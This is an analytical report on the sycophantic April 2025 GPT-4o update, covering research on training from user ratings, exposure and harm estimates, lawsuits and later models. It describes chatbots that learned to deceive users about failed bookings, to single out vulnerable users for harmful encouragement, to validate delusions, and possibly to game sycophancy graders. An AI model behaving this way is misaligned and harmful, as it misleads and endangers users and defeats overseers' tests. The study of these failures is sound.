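The clearest early warning about thumbs ratings came about five months before the April update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that small chatbots trained on positive and negative ratings quickly learned to manipulate users. The chatbots are old by today's standards, and other AI models played the users because running some of the experiments on real people would have been unethical.

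The researchers set up four situations. In one, a user with a problem such as drug use asked a chatbot therapist for support. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The other two involved political questions and advice about whether to try something harmful. In each round, simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained it on those with especially high or low ratings.

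The chatbots started from a model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training, they were encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views. The developers had rewarded these behaviors only indirectly, by rewarding the chatbots for satisfying users.

Not everyone would give a good rating to a therapist who encouraged their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a few users who would. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behave harmfully with them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Most of the descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to spot, but the result also held with less obvious clues.

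Any test that looks at averages can miss this. If 98 per cent of users get good answers and the other 2 per cent are delighted with bad ones, every approval figure improves. Standard sycophancy tests may not help much either. The trained models often scored about the same on them as before, and in the 2 per cent experiment there was no difference. A sycophancy test in OpenAI's release process might have caught HH, because HH flattered nearly everyone, but it could easily miss a model that was sycophantic only with certain people.

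A model can single people out only if it has information about them. ChatGPT's memory supplies such information, and the April update changed memory along with other features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of such information in 14 models from several companies. When they placed a short profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to facts about the user.

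The effect shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science separated the profile from the message. The results show that a model can become more sycophantic without new training, simply because it has more information about the user. They don't show how often memory misleads actual ChatGPT users, because the profiles and messages were synthetic and the researchers designed the messages to tempt models into agreeing.

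### Sycophancy that approval did not create

Sycophancy has other sources besides training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of publicly available models, from base models with no post-training to finished assistants. It used multiple-choice questions to measure two ways a user can sway a model.

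Even the base models leaned towards the user's opinion when it appeared alongside the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's opinion than to an unreliable stranger's. Human writing presumably contains many cases in which a confident claim is followed by a matching answer, so a model can pick up this habit just by learning to predict text.

By contrast, when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model abandoned them more often than its base model did. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the Tülu 3 models give way less often, but the OLMo 2 models gave way more often after every stage.

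These were fairly small models, and choosing between lettered options is very different from praising someone's manuscript. Still, the results make it unlikely that GPT-4o's sycophancy began with thumbs ratings. They are consistent with OpenAI's more modest claim that the ratings amplified a tendency the model already had. Under the formula from Theorem 1, training can only make agreement more common if the starting model already sometimes agrees.

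Replacing human raters with AI does not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the guide for social harmony, the AI judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on 20 such guides, small models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on guides that favoured the opposite values.

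The researchers picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. The 3-point difference is also small, but it grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after ten steps, and the guides that produced it described qualities most people would want in an assistant.

### Repairing the reward

If a biased reward causes the problem, a company can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, and prove that this penalty changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible.

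In the worked example with all three changes, an agreeing answer earns 0.56 and a correcting one 0.44, so a penalty of 0.12 on agreeing answers is needed to cancel the difference. The penalty lowers the agreement rate from 35 per cent to 30 per cent, the starting model's rate. But the rate was 11 per cent before the three changes, so a company that applied the penalty could truthfully say that training no longer increased sycophancy while releasing a model that agreed nearly three times as often as its last one.

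The penalty also requires a program that can reliably recognise when an answer agrees with a false belief. That is feasible for factual questions with an answer key, but much harder when an answer vaguely endorses somebody's life choices. A model in training may also learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not test their penalty in a training run.

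Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy experiment, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

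Han and colleagues suggest the simpler safeguard of counting users' approval only when an answer has already scored well for helpfulness. They also recommend training several versions with different weights on approval and comparing them. When they did this, a weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the larger weight's gain in Love reactions, with a much smaller loss of helpfulness and no obvious tricks. OpenAI could use such a comparison to see how its model changes as approval counts for more, but only if it also measures something besides approval.

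### Why smaller steps do not remove a shared bias

OpenAI could have foreseen that training on thumbs ratings might make a model sycophantic. Anthropic's 2023 study had found that people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them over accurate ones, and in November 2024 Williams and colleagues had warned specifically about thumbs-up feedback. OpenAI had already named sycophancy as a fault in its Model Spec. But nobody could have worked out from this research how large the effect would be in GPT-4o, because that depended on OpenAI's other rewards and the weight it gave each one.

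Making smaller changes limits how much any one release can go wrong, so supporters of iterative deployment might see this problem as a reason to make them. But if every change pushes the model in the same direction, many small changes will eventually have the same effect as a few large ones.

In the worked example with all three changes in place, the company could train the model four times with an optimization strength of 0.5 instead of once with a strength of 2, starting each round from the model the previous one produced. Under the training formula, agreement with the false belief would rise from 30 per cent to 31.3, 32.6, 33.9 and finally 35.3 per cent, exactly the same as after the single round. Each round would add at most about 1.4 points and raise users' approval.

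Smaller updates can make such a bias harder to notice. The bias in HH was obvious partly because HH was so different from the version people had used the week before. Had OpenAI reached the same point over a year of updates, users would have had less contrast to complain about, and rolling back the latest update would have undone only a small part of the change.

A later, sillier fault in OpenAI's models developed in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had "unknowingly" given high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. One goblin in an answer seemed harmless, even charming, but goblins appeared more often over several generations of models until employees began reporting them. OpenAI contrasted this gradual increase with ordinary faults, which show up as a sudden change in a test score and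 can be traced to a particular update.

The habit of mentioning goblins also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The rest came from other modes, which had picked up the habit through a feedback loop in training. Unearned praise is harder to recognise and count than mentions of goblins, and many more users welcome it.

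Small steps help when a company learns something between them that is not already in its training signal. In the example with three changes, a company that compared each new version only with the last one would see agreement with the false belief rise by 6, 8 and then 10 points. If it compared each version with the original model, it would see the total rise reach 24 points. But it would have to measure agreement directly, because the same rise would appear as an improvement in users' ratings.

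## How many people were exposed and what harm can be traced to the update

HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, probably reached between 290 million and 500 million people. Many ChatGPT users reported serious harm in the months before and after, but no published evidence ties a particular injury to HH.

### The number of people exposed

OpenAI has not published the number of people who used HH, but it has reported 500 million weekly users, and everyone had HH for about four days. If each user opened ChatGPT on only one day a week, with visits spread evenly, four days would include four sevenths of them, or about 286 million. If they all used ChatGPT every day, HH would have reached all 500 million. The real number is probably in between, though it could be a little below 286 million because the four days included a weekend and paying users could choose other models. For the two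 and a half days before OpenAI changed the system prompt, the same reasoning gives 180 million to 500 million.

These people used HH at least once, but many will have asked for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Chatterji and colleagues that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of conversations with HH contained harmful flattery.

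Estimating the harm requires three figures besides the number of users: the share of users who asked about something important, the share of those who got a bad answer, and the share of those who acted on it. If we invent a value of 1 per cent for each, 300 million users would yield 300 people who acted on bad advice. At 0.1 per cent each, the result would be less than one person, and at 10 per cent it would be 300,000. Because the results vary so widely, we can infer little about the damage from the number of users alone.

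### What a 1 per cent stage would have changed

A simple model of exposure is

people exposed = share of users given the version × users active before a signal triggers a response

With a full release the share is 1, which gives the 290 million to 500 million exposed users above. If OpenAI had released HH to 1 per cent of users and responded just as quickly, it would have exposed 2.9 million to 5 million.

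The response time depends on how the company finds the fault. The table assumes that 200 million people use ChatGPT each day, the low end of the "hundreds of millions" that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention, and that one in 100,000 users of the new version complains each day.

| What makes the company act | Full release | 1% stage |
|---|---|---|
| Graders notice the flattery after one day | 200 million people exposed | 2 million people exposed |
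| The company receives 5,000 complaints | Everyone has the version for 2.5 days | One user in 100 has it for 250 days |
| User ratings fall | Never happens, because users like the version | Never happens, so the company releases it to everyone |

If the company waits for a fixed number of complaints, a smaller stage only lengthens the wait. In both cases, users spend a total of 500 million days with the faulty version before the company responds. The 1 per cent stage spares most people, but a few million have the version for eight months, which could be worse for anyone whose false beliefs it gradually strengthens.

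A company can avoid the long wait by comparing complaint rates between the old and new versions, but it has to know which version each person was using. It can look this up for feedback sent through ChatGPT, but often not for a screenshot posted on X. Public complaints probably alerted OpenAI in April.

The last row is closest to what happened, because the A/B test was already a small release stage. HH did well in it, and OpenAI later admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. If OpenAI had added a stage for 1 per cent of users and judged it by the same ratings and usage figures, it would probably still have released HH to everyone, only a little later.

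With the right measurement, even a 1 per cent stage would have been far larger than necessary. Suppose the old version gave unearned praise in 10 per cent of answers and the new one in 20 per cent. Graders could reliably tell the two apart with about 400 answers from each, because the difference would be four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). OpenAI could have collected those answers without releasing HH to anyone.

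### Why small tests miss rare harm

Flattery was common in HH's answers, but serious harm was presumably rare, so a test would need many more people to detect it than to detect flattery. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI-associated psychosis is a distinct condition, gives this as a weekly figure, equal to about 560,000 of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT.

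At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include about seven such people, or about 14 if a new version doubled the rate. But two groups of 10,000 using the same version would differ by seven or more roughly one time in 12, so the company could easily attribute the increase to chance.

A standard approximation gives the number of people a company needs in each group:

users per group ≈ 7.84 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

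The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| Increase in the rate | New rate | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| 50% | 0.105% | 112,000 |
| 20% | 0.084% | 620,000 |
| 10% | 0.077% | 2.4 million |

A first stage covering 1 per cent of users, or 5 million weekly users, would provide a large enough sample for every row in the table. This is the best statistical argument for a staged rollout, but it holds only if the company searches conversations for signs of distress, which OpenAI was not yet doing in April.

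A small test can also miss a rare harm completely. If a version seriously harms one user in 100,000, a test with 10,000 people has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. If a test finds no cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of people tested, which statisticians call the "rule of three". With 10,000 people, that's three in 10,000, or 150,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

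We can't use the 0.07 per cent figure to estimate how much harm HH did. It dates from after the release of GPT-5, which was less validating, so the rate under HH could have been higher. It also doesn't identify a cause, since people who already have psychosis use chatbots too. *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that the figure does not separate psychosis from delusions associated with AI, and says that no one has yet established that chatbots cause psychosis.

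If that rate was the same in April, 200,000 to 350,000 of HH's users were already showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who could make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. That would be at least 14 million of HH's users, most of whom presumably came to no harm.

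### Reports from the people affected

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

The reporters were looking for crises, so their cases can show what happened to particular people but not how common such crises were. They describe ChatGPT's effect on some people "throughout this spring and summer" and do not say how many of the 50 people had used HH. Many relationships with ChatGPT lasted weeks or months. Georgetown Law describes a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia whose romantic relationship with the chatbot drove him into erratic behaviour. He died after charging at police officers with a knife. A relationship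 like that could have begun before HH, continued through it and ended under a later version.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed a larger set of 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half described the writer's own experience, and the rest came from relatives, partners and friends. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68 per cent of the reports. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

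Only 86 reports gave the month when the harm began, and in most of them it was between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this was around the time of the sycophantic update, but also that OpenAI introduced memory across conversations in April and that more people were using chatbots anyway. The survey opened in August, so people may also have been more likely to report recent problems.

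HH was available to everyone for about four of the 183 days in those six months. If all 86 cases had begun in that period, spread evenly, about two would have started during HH's four days. If HH had doubled the daily rate, it would have added only about two more, too few to notice in a monthly chart. Someone could also have formed a false belief while using HH and become ill weeks later.

The researchers say their findings are preliminary and don't show prevalence or cause. They could not verify anyone's diagnosis, and the clinicians agreed only moderately about which reports described delusions. Two of the researchers receive OpenAI funding for separate mental health research.

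### Chat logs and Reddit posts

Chat logs are better evidence than memories because they preserve what the model wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand.

More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5 per cent described the user or their ideas as greatly significant. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in about 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent.

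GPT-4o was used in 81 per cent of the conversations, but the researchers could not identify the model that nine of the 19 people had used. They do not report separate results for HH. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months, so HH could account for only part of what they read. The study also had no comparison group of people who used ChatGPT heavily without coming to harm. It shows that sycophancy was very common in these conversations, but not that it caused the delusions.

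Other evidence suggests that models besides HH also have the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026), which made tests from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with such spirals.

Dai and colleagues studied a much larger group through 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They labelled the posts by subject and looked for changes around OpenAI's major releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, nearly a year before the April 2025 update.

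The researchers' monitoring method could have raised an alert about the therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that it had learned how many people were seeking "deeply personal advice". But this result relies on hindsight, because the researchers already knew that therapy would matter. When they used subject categories drawn only from the forum's first months, the method never raised an alert.

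Posts about therapy also don't necessarily report harm, and 20 per cent of those about therapy but not companionship described ChatGPT's positive impact on the writer. Reddit users tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and more of them are male. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim.

Their data also show how easily HH could be blamed for an unrelated change. On 18 April 2025, the method detected that the forum's subjects had changed enough to need new categories. The new subjects included Google's Gemini and requests for personalised images. If the change had come ten days later, HH would have looked like an obvious explanation.

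*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 Reddit posts to measure how opinions changed around the release of named models. It did not study whether the models had harmed users. HH had no public name when users complained about it, so a method like this would count their posts as being about GPT-4o.

### Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

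The best-known case began before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI started releasing the update 13 days later. The update therefore played no part in his death, unless he was one of the few people in its A/B test.

Accounts differ on when Raine first discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date it to March 2025, but a timeline in the trade publication PPC Land lists him confiding suicidal thoughts in December 2024. According to the family's complaint, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, ChatGPT had begun discussing methods by January. All three accounts place the start of these conversations before OpenAI released GG on 27 March. GG was the default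 version when he died, and according to the Times, OpenAI later restored it.

Raine's parents argue that GPT-4o's humanlike character and tendency to flatter led to their son's death, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their complaint attributes the death to deliberate design choices, saying it "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", and does not present it as the result of one bad update.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and concluded from his full chat history that ChatGPT did not cause it. In a court filing described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it.

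Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Raine but also discouraged him from telling his family. Even if it urged him to seek help many times, its other messages could still have done him serious harm. A court would have to decide whether those messages contributed to his death, and we would learn little about HH from its decision.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Raine's mentions of suicide. If so, OpenAI already had software that could recognise such messages, although according to the Times it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. OpenAI might therefore have been able to look for rare harm during a staged rollout without building a new tool.

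Other families have since sued. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits in the city's Superior Court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families don't yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

Eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

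OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more safeguards, but acknowledged that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent investigations. The allegations concern how OpenAI designed and described ChatGPT in general, so the states could win without showing that HH harmed anyone. The lawsuits may still produce useful evidence, because OpenAI's records presumably show which version generated each message.

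### Separating HH from the versions around it

To show that HH caused harm, researchers would have to compare people who used it with similar people who used another version at the same time. OpenAI made such a comparison in its A/B test, and could search both groups' conversations for signs of distress using the methods it developed later in 2025. If the test was small, the result might well be inconclusive, for the reasons given above. OpenAI could also compare people who received HH on the Thursday with those who received it on the Friday. That would involve many more users, but their exposure would differ by only about a day. The company has not published either comparison.

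Outsiders cannot run these comparisons, and they can no longer test HH directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that even later versions of GPT-4o were difficult to study. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the ChatGPT website and others through OpenAI's API for developers. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, although OpenAI described the two models as equivalent. When the researchers retested one of the API models two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

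HH certainly gave some people dangerous encouragement, and OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic answers can "cause distress". It probably also led some people to do things they would not otherwise have done. With around 300 million users or more, it would be surprising if nobody had been harmed by following its advice. But most of the crises described in the Times investigation, the support group's reports and the lawsuits probably had little to do with HH, because it was available only briefly and the same problems appeared before and after it.

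If the April update caused only a small part of the harm, withdrawing it could prevent only a small part. That would make the update look less harmful but OpenAI's wider record worse.

### Whether users could reverse the harm

Users could not always undo what they had done under the update, even after OpenAI rolled it back. Someone who believed an inflated opinion of their manuscript could get a second opinion and suffer only some embarrassment. Someone who put $30,000 into a joke product might recover part of the money. A person who stopped taking medication could start again, but they might relapse in the meantime and lose a job or a relationship, or die.

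The reports that Morrin and colleagues studied suggest how long such harm can last. Of the 84 that gave a duration, half described symptoms lasting four months or more. A third of all the reports mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and 17 per cent mentioned the loss of a job. Only eight said the person had recovered, though many didn't say whether the person had or not. These figures come from people who sought out a support group, and few of the cases can have begun while the update was live. But if the update set off an episode like these, rolling it back a few days later would not have ended the episode.

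The rollback may not have removed HH's influence from ChatGPT. Users could still reread HH's answers in their chat history. If they continued an old conversation, the restored version would have answered with HH's earlier messages in its context. The new memory feature could also have carried material from those conversations into later ones. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

OpenAI could have dealt with some of this by contacting users, as a carmaker does when it recalls a faulty model. It presumably knew which accounts had used HH and when, so it could have put a notice above those conversations asking users to check any advice about their health or money with someone else. Neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions such a notice.

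## How later OpenAI releases compare

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model several times since it withdrew the April update. Some of these releases allow a rough comparison, because they show what the company had begun to measure and how it acted on a bad result. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5, a much larger change than the April update. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

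### GPT-5 and its sycophancy test

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model for most questions with a slower one that reasons before it answers, and a router chose between them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o.

OpenAI had tried to restrain GPT-4o with a new system prompt, but it considered prompts less effective than post-training, so it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests released with the model, describes how the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI then compared the new models with the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad answer.

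| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking (the slower model) | 0.040 |

If the score is the share of sycophantic answers, the fast model's rate fell from 14.5 per cent to 5.2 per cent.

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers to real users during early A/B tests. It was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The April 2025 A/B test had shown only whether people liked HH and came back to it.

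OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so we should expect it to do well on a similar test. A model can improve such a score by becoming more honest or, as Adler had warned, by learning what the grader overlooks. The A/B figures come from new conversations, but OpenAI didn't say whether it used a different grader for them, and it published only the relative fall. The baseline was the version of GPT-4o in use in August, so HH still has no published score.

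OpenAI acknowledged that it was still developing tests for emotional dependency and distress. On 3 October, within two months of the large release, a smaller update to the default model made another substantial change to how ChatGPT treated people in distress. OpenAI had worked on it with more than 170 mental health experts. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the work led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards.

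### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI models, describes an immediate backlash from users who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Kirgis and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report from 8 August, the day after the launch, in which Altman talked about bringing GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored the model, and the researchers later tested it through paid accounts. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after first removing it.

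Some of the people who complained may have missed something other than the flattery. Lai's study of about 1,500 posts on X from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, as summarised by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, found that some people had built their work around the model and lost functions they relied on, while others felt they had lost a friend. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a similar backlash on Reddit, followed by a recovery around the release of GPT-5.1. The share of Reddit posts that were negative about OpenAI had also been rising for years, from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025, so some of the anger at GPT-5 probably had other causes.

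Still, the backlash weakens the argument that a company can always undo a mistake. In April, OpenAI removed the sycophantic version within days of users complaining about it. Many of those who complained in August wanted the more sycophantic model back, and it stayed for another six months. OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time during those months but didn't, because many customers would have objected.

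How long people have used a model seems to greatly affect how hard it is to withdraw. HH was available to everyone for about four days, too short for many people to grow attached to it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for nearly 15 months when OpenAI withdrew it, and its milder, longer-lasting sycophancy was harder to remove than the crude version that had embarrassed the company. If OpenAI had kept HH until the summer, some of its users might have campaigned for it too. Such attachment is a good reason to catch this kind of fault early, besides the harm the fault does in the meantime.

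There was a case for bringing GPT-4o back. Removing a model people depend on can hurt them, especially without notice, and an optional model reaches far fewer people than a default one. But the people who chose GPT-4o over its replacement probably included many of those most attached to it, and some of them may have been the most susceptible to its influence. OpenAI might have done better to announce a retirement date in advance and keep the old model available while it adjusted the new one's tone.

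*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites evidence that making a model's answers warmer can make it more sycophantic. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but a company that responds to complaints about coldness should repeat its sycophancy tests after each change, even if the change only affects style.

### An audit of delusional conversations

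Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, published an audit in April 2026 that compares GPT-4o, the model users had fought to keep, with GPT-5 in conversations where sycophancy can do serious damage. The audit provides an independent check on OpenAI's figures.

The researchers took 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark. Some are about conspiracies involving vaccines, UFOs or weather control, some come from a user with signs of psychosis or mania, and others explore pseudo-scientific ideas. Another AI model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each opening with both models, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API. For the website, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

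Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every answer for eight behaviours. The four harmful ones were sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice. The other four were pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer subject and suggesting outside help. Graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the total strength per turn.

On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. For sycophancy alone, Klem and Peters quote average scores from the audit of 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, a fall of 53 per cent. OpenAI's A/B tests showed larger falls, of 69 and 75 per cent, but the measurements aren't directly comparable because OpenAI sampled ordinary answers, whereas the audit measured the strength of sycophancy in conversations that invited it.

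GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. It suggested outside help about as often as GPT-4o did, but at better times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, even as the simulated user became more absorbed in the delusion. GPT-5's suggestions increased through most of the conversation. In one exchange about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial. GPT-5 also had odd lapses. After encouraging a simulated user who had agreed to call a crisis line, it carried on cheerfully while the user claimed to be typing from an ambulance.

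The audit had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route. The two human graders agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.41), though the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used. The researchers ran the website conversations in temporary chats, so the results don't show the effects of ChatGPT's memory. Real delusional conversations can also last far longer than the audit's 20 turns.

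GPT-5's results changed between August and October, which complicates comparisons between releases. In SpiralBench's API tests in mid-August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on these 14 openings. In the audit in early October, the ratio was reversed under the same model name. OpenAI's update for people in distress came out on 3 October and may explain the change, although Kirgis and colleagues don't establish this. If it does, some of the improvement they credit to GPT-5 came from a small update rather than the large August release. The August release probably accounts for some of it too, because GPT-5 was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in SpiralBench's tests at launch.

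### How sycophantic models are now

Some forms of sycophancy have since increased, while others have decreased. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

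Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. Models now abandon a correct answer much less often when a user challenges it, which was one of the first forms of sycophancy that researchers tested. But the tendency to match praise to the user's own preference was stronger than in the original study, which was true of only three of the 50 effects. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, simplifies this in its headline, which translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more". The claim about flattery is true of this kind of praise, but not of sycophancy in general.

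Developers have made more progress on sycophancy that they can check against an answer key than on the kind of praise that made HH notorious.

Models vary in how often they affirm a user's false claim, even on plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on a false statement, for example that a square has five sides. Across seven models, the share of answers that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08 to 12.3 per cent. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same claim, so a test that stops after one question could miss their errors.

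Klem and Peters studied the social side of sycophancy in ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases where the forum had decided that the writer was. An AI grader judged whether a model validated the writer anyway, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's description of events. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 1,000 conflicts told from each side in turn, to see whether a model would side with the narrator both times.

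The models were generally more sycophantic in the apps that the public uses than through the API. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the app, which would raise a rate of 20 per cent to about 65 per cent. But DeepSeek sided with both parties in 43 per cent of conflicts in its app and 82.3 per cent through the API, and Kirgis and colleagues had also found GPT-4o worse through the API. Outside researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results to estimate what ordinary users see. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96 per cent of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs.

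The Reddit test calls for some caution because a gentle answer to someone who has behaved badly may be good advice, and a forum's verdict can be wrong. Clearing both sides of the same conflict is a better sign of sycophancy, since the two verdicts are unlikely to both be right. A model's ranking can also depend on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic of a group of models on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic of the same group on the social test.

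Real conversation histories can also make a model more sycophantic, as synthetic user profiles did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when given this context. Stored user profiles increased agreement the most, by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were 2025 models, but chatbots still store information about their users, and most tests begin with a blank conversation.

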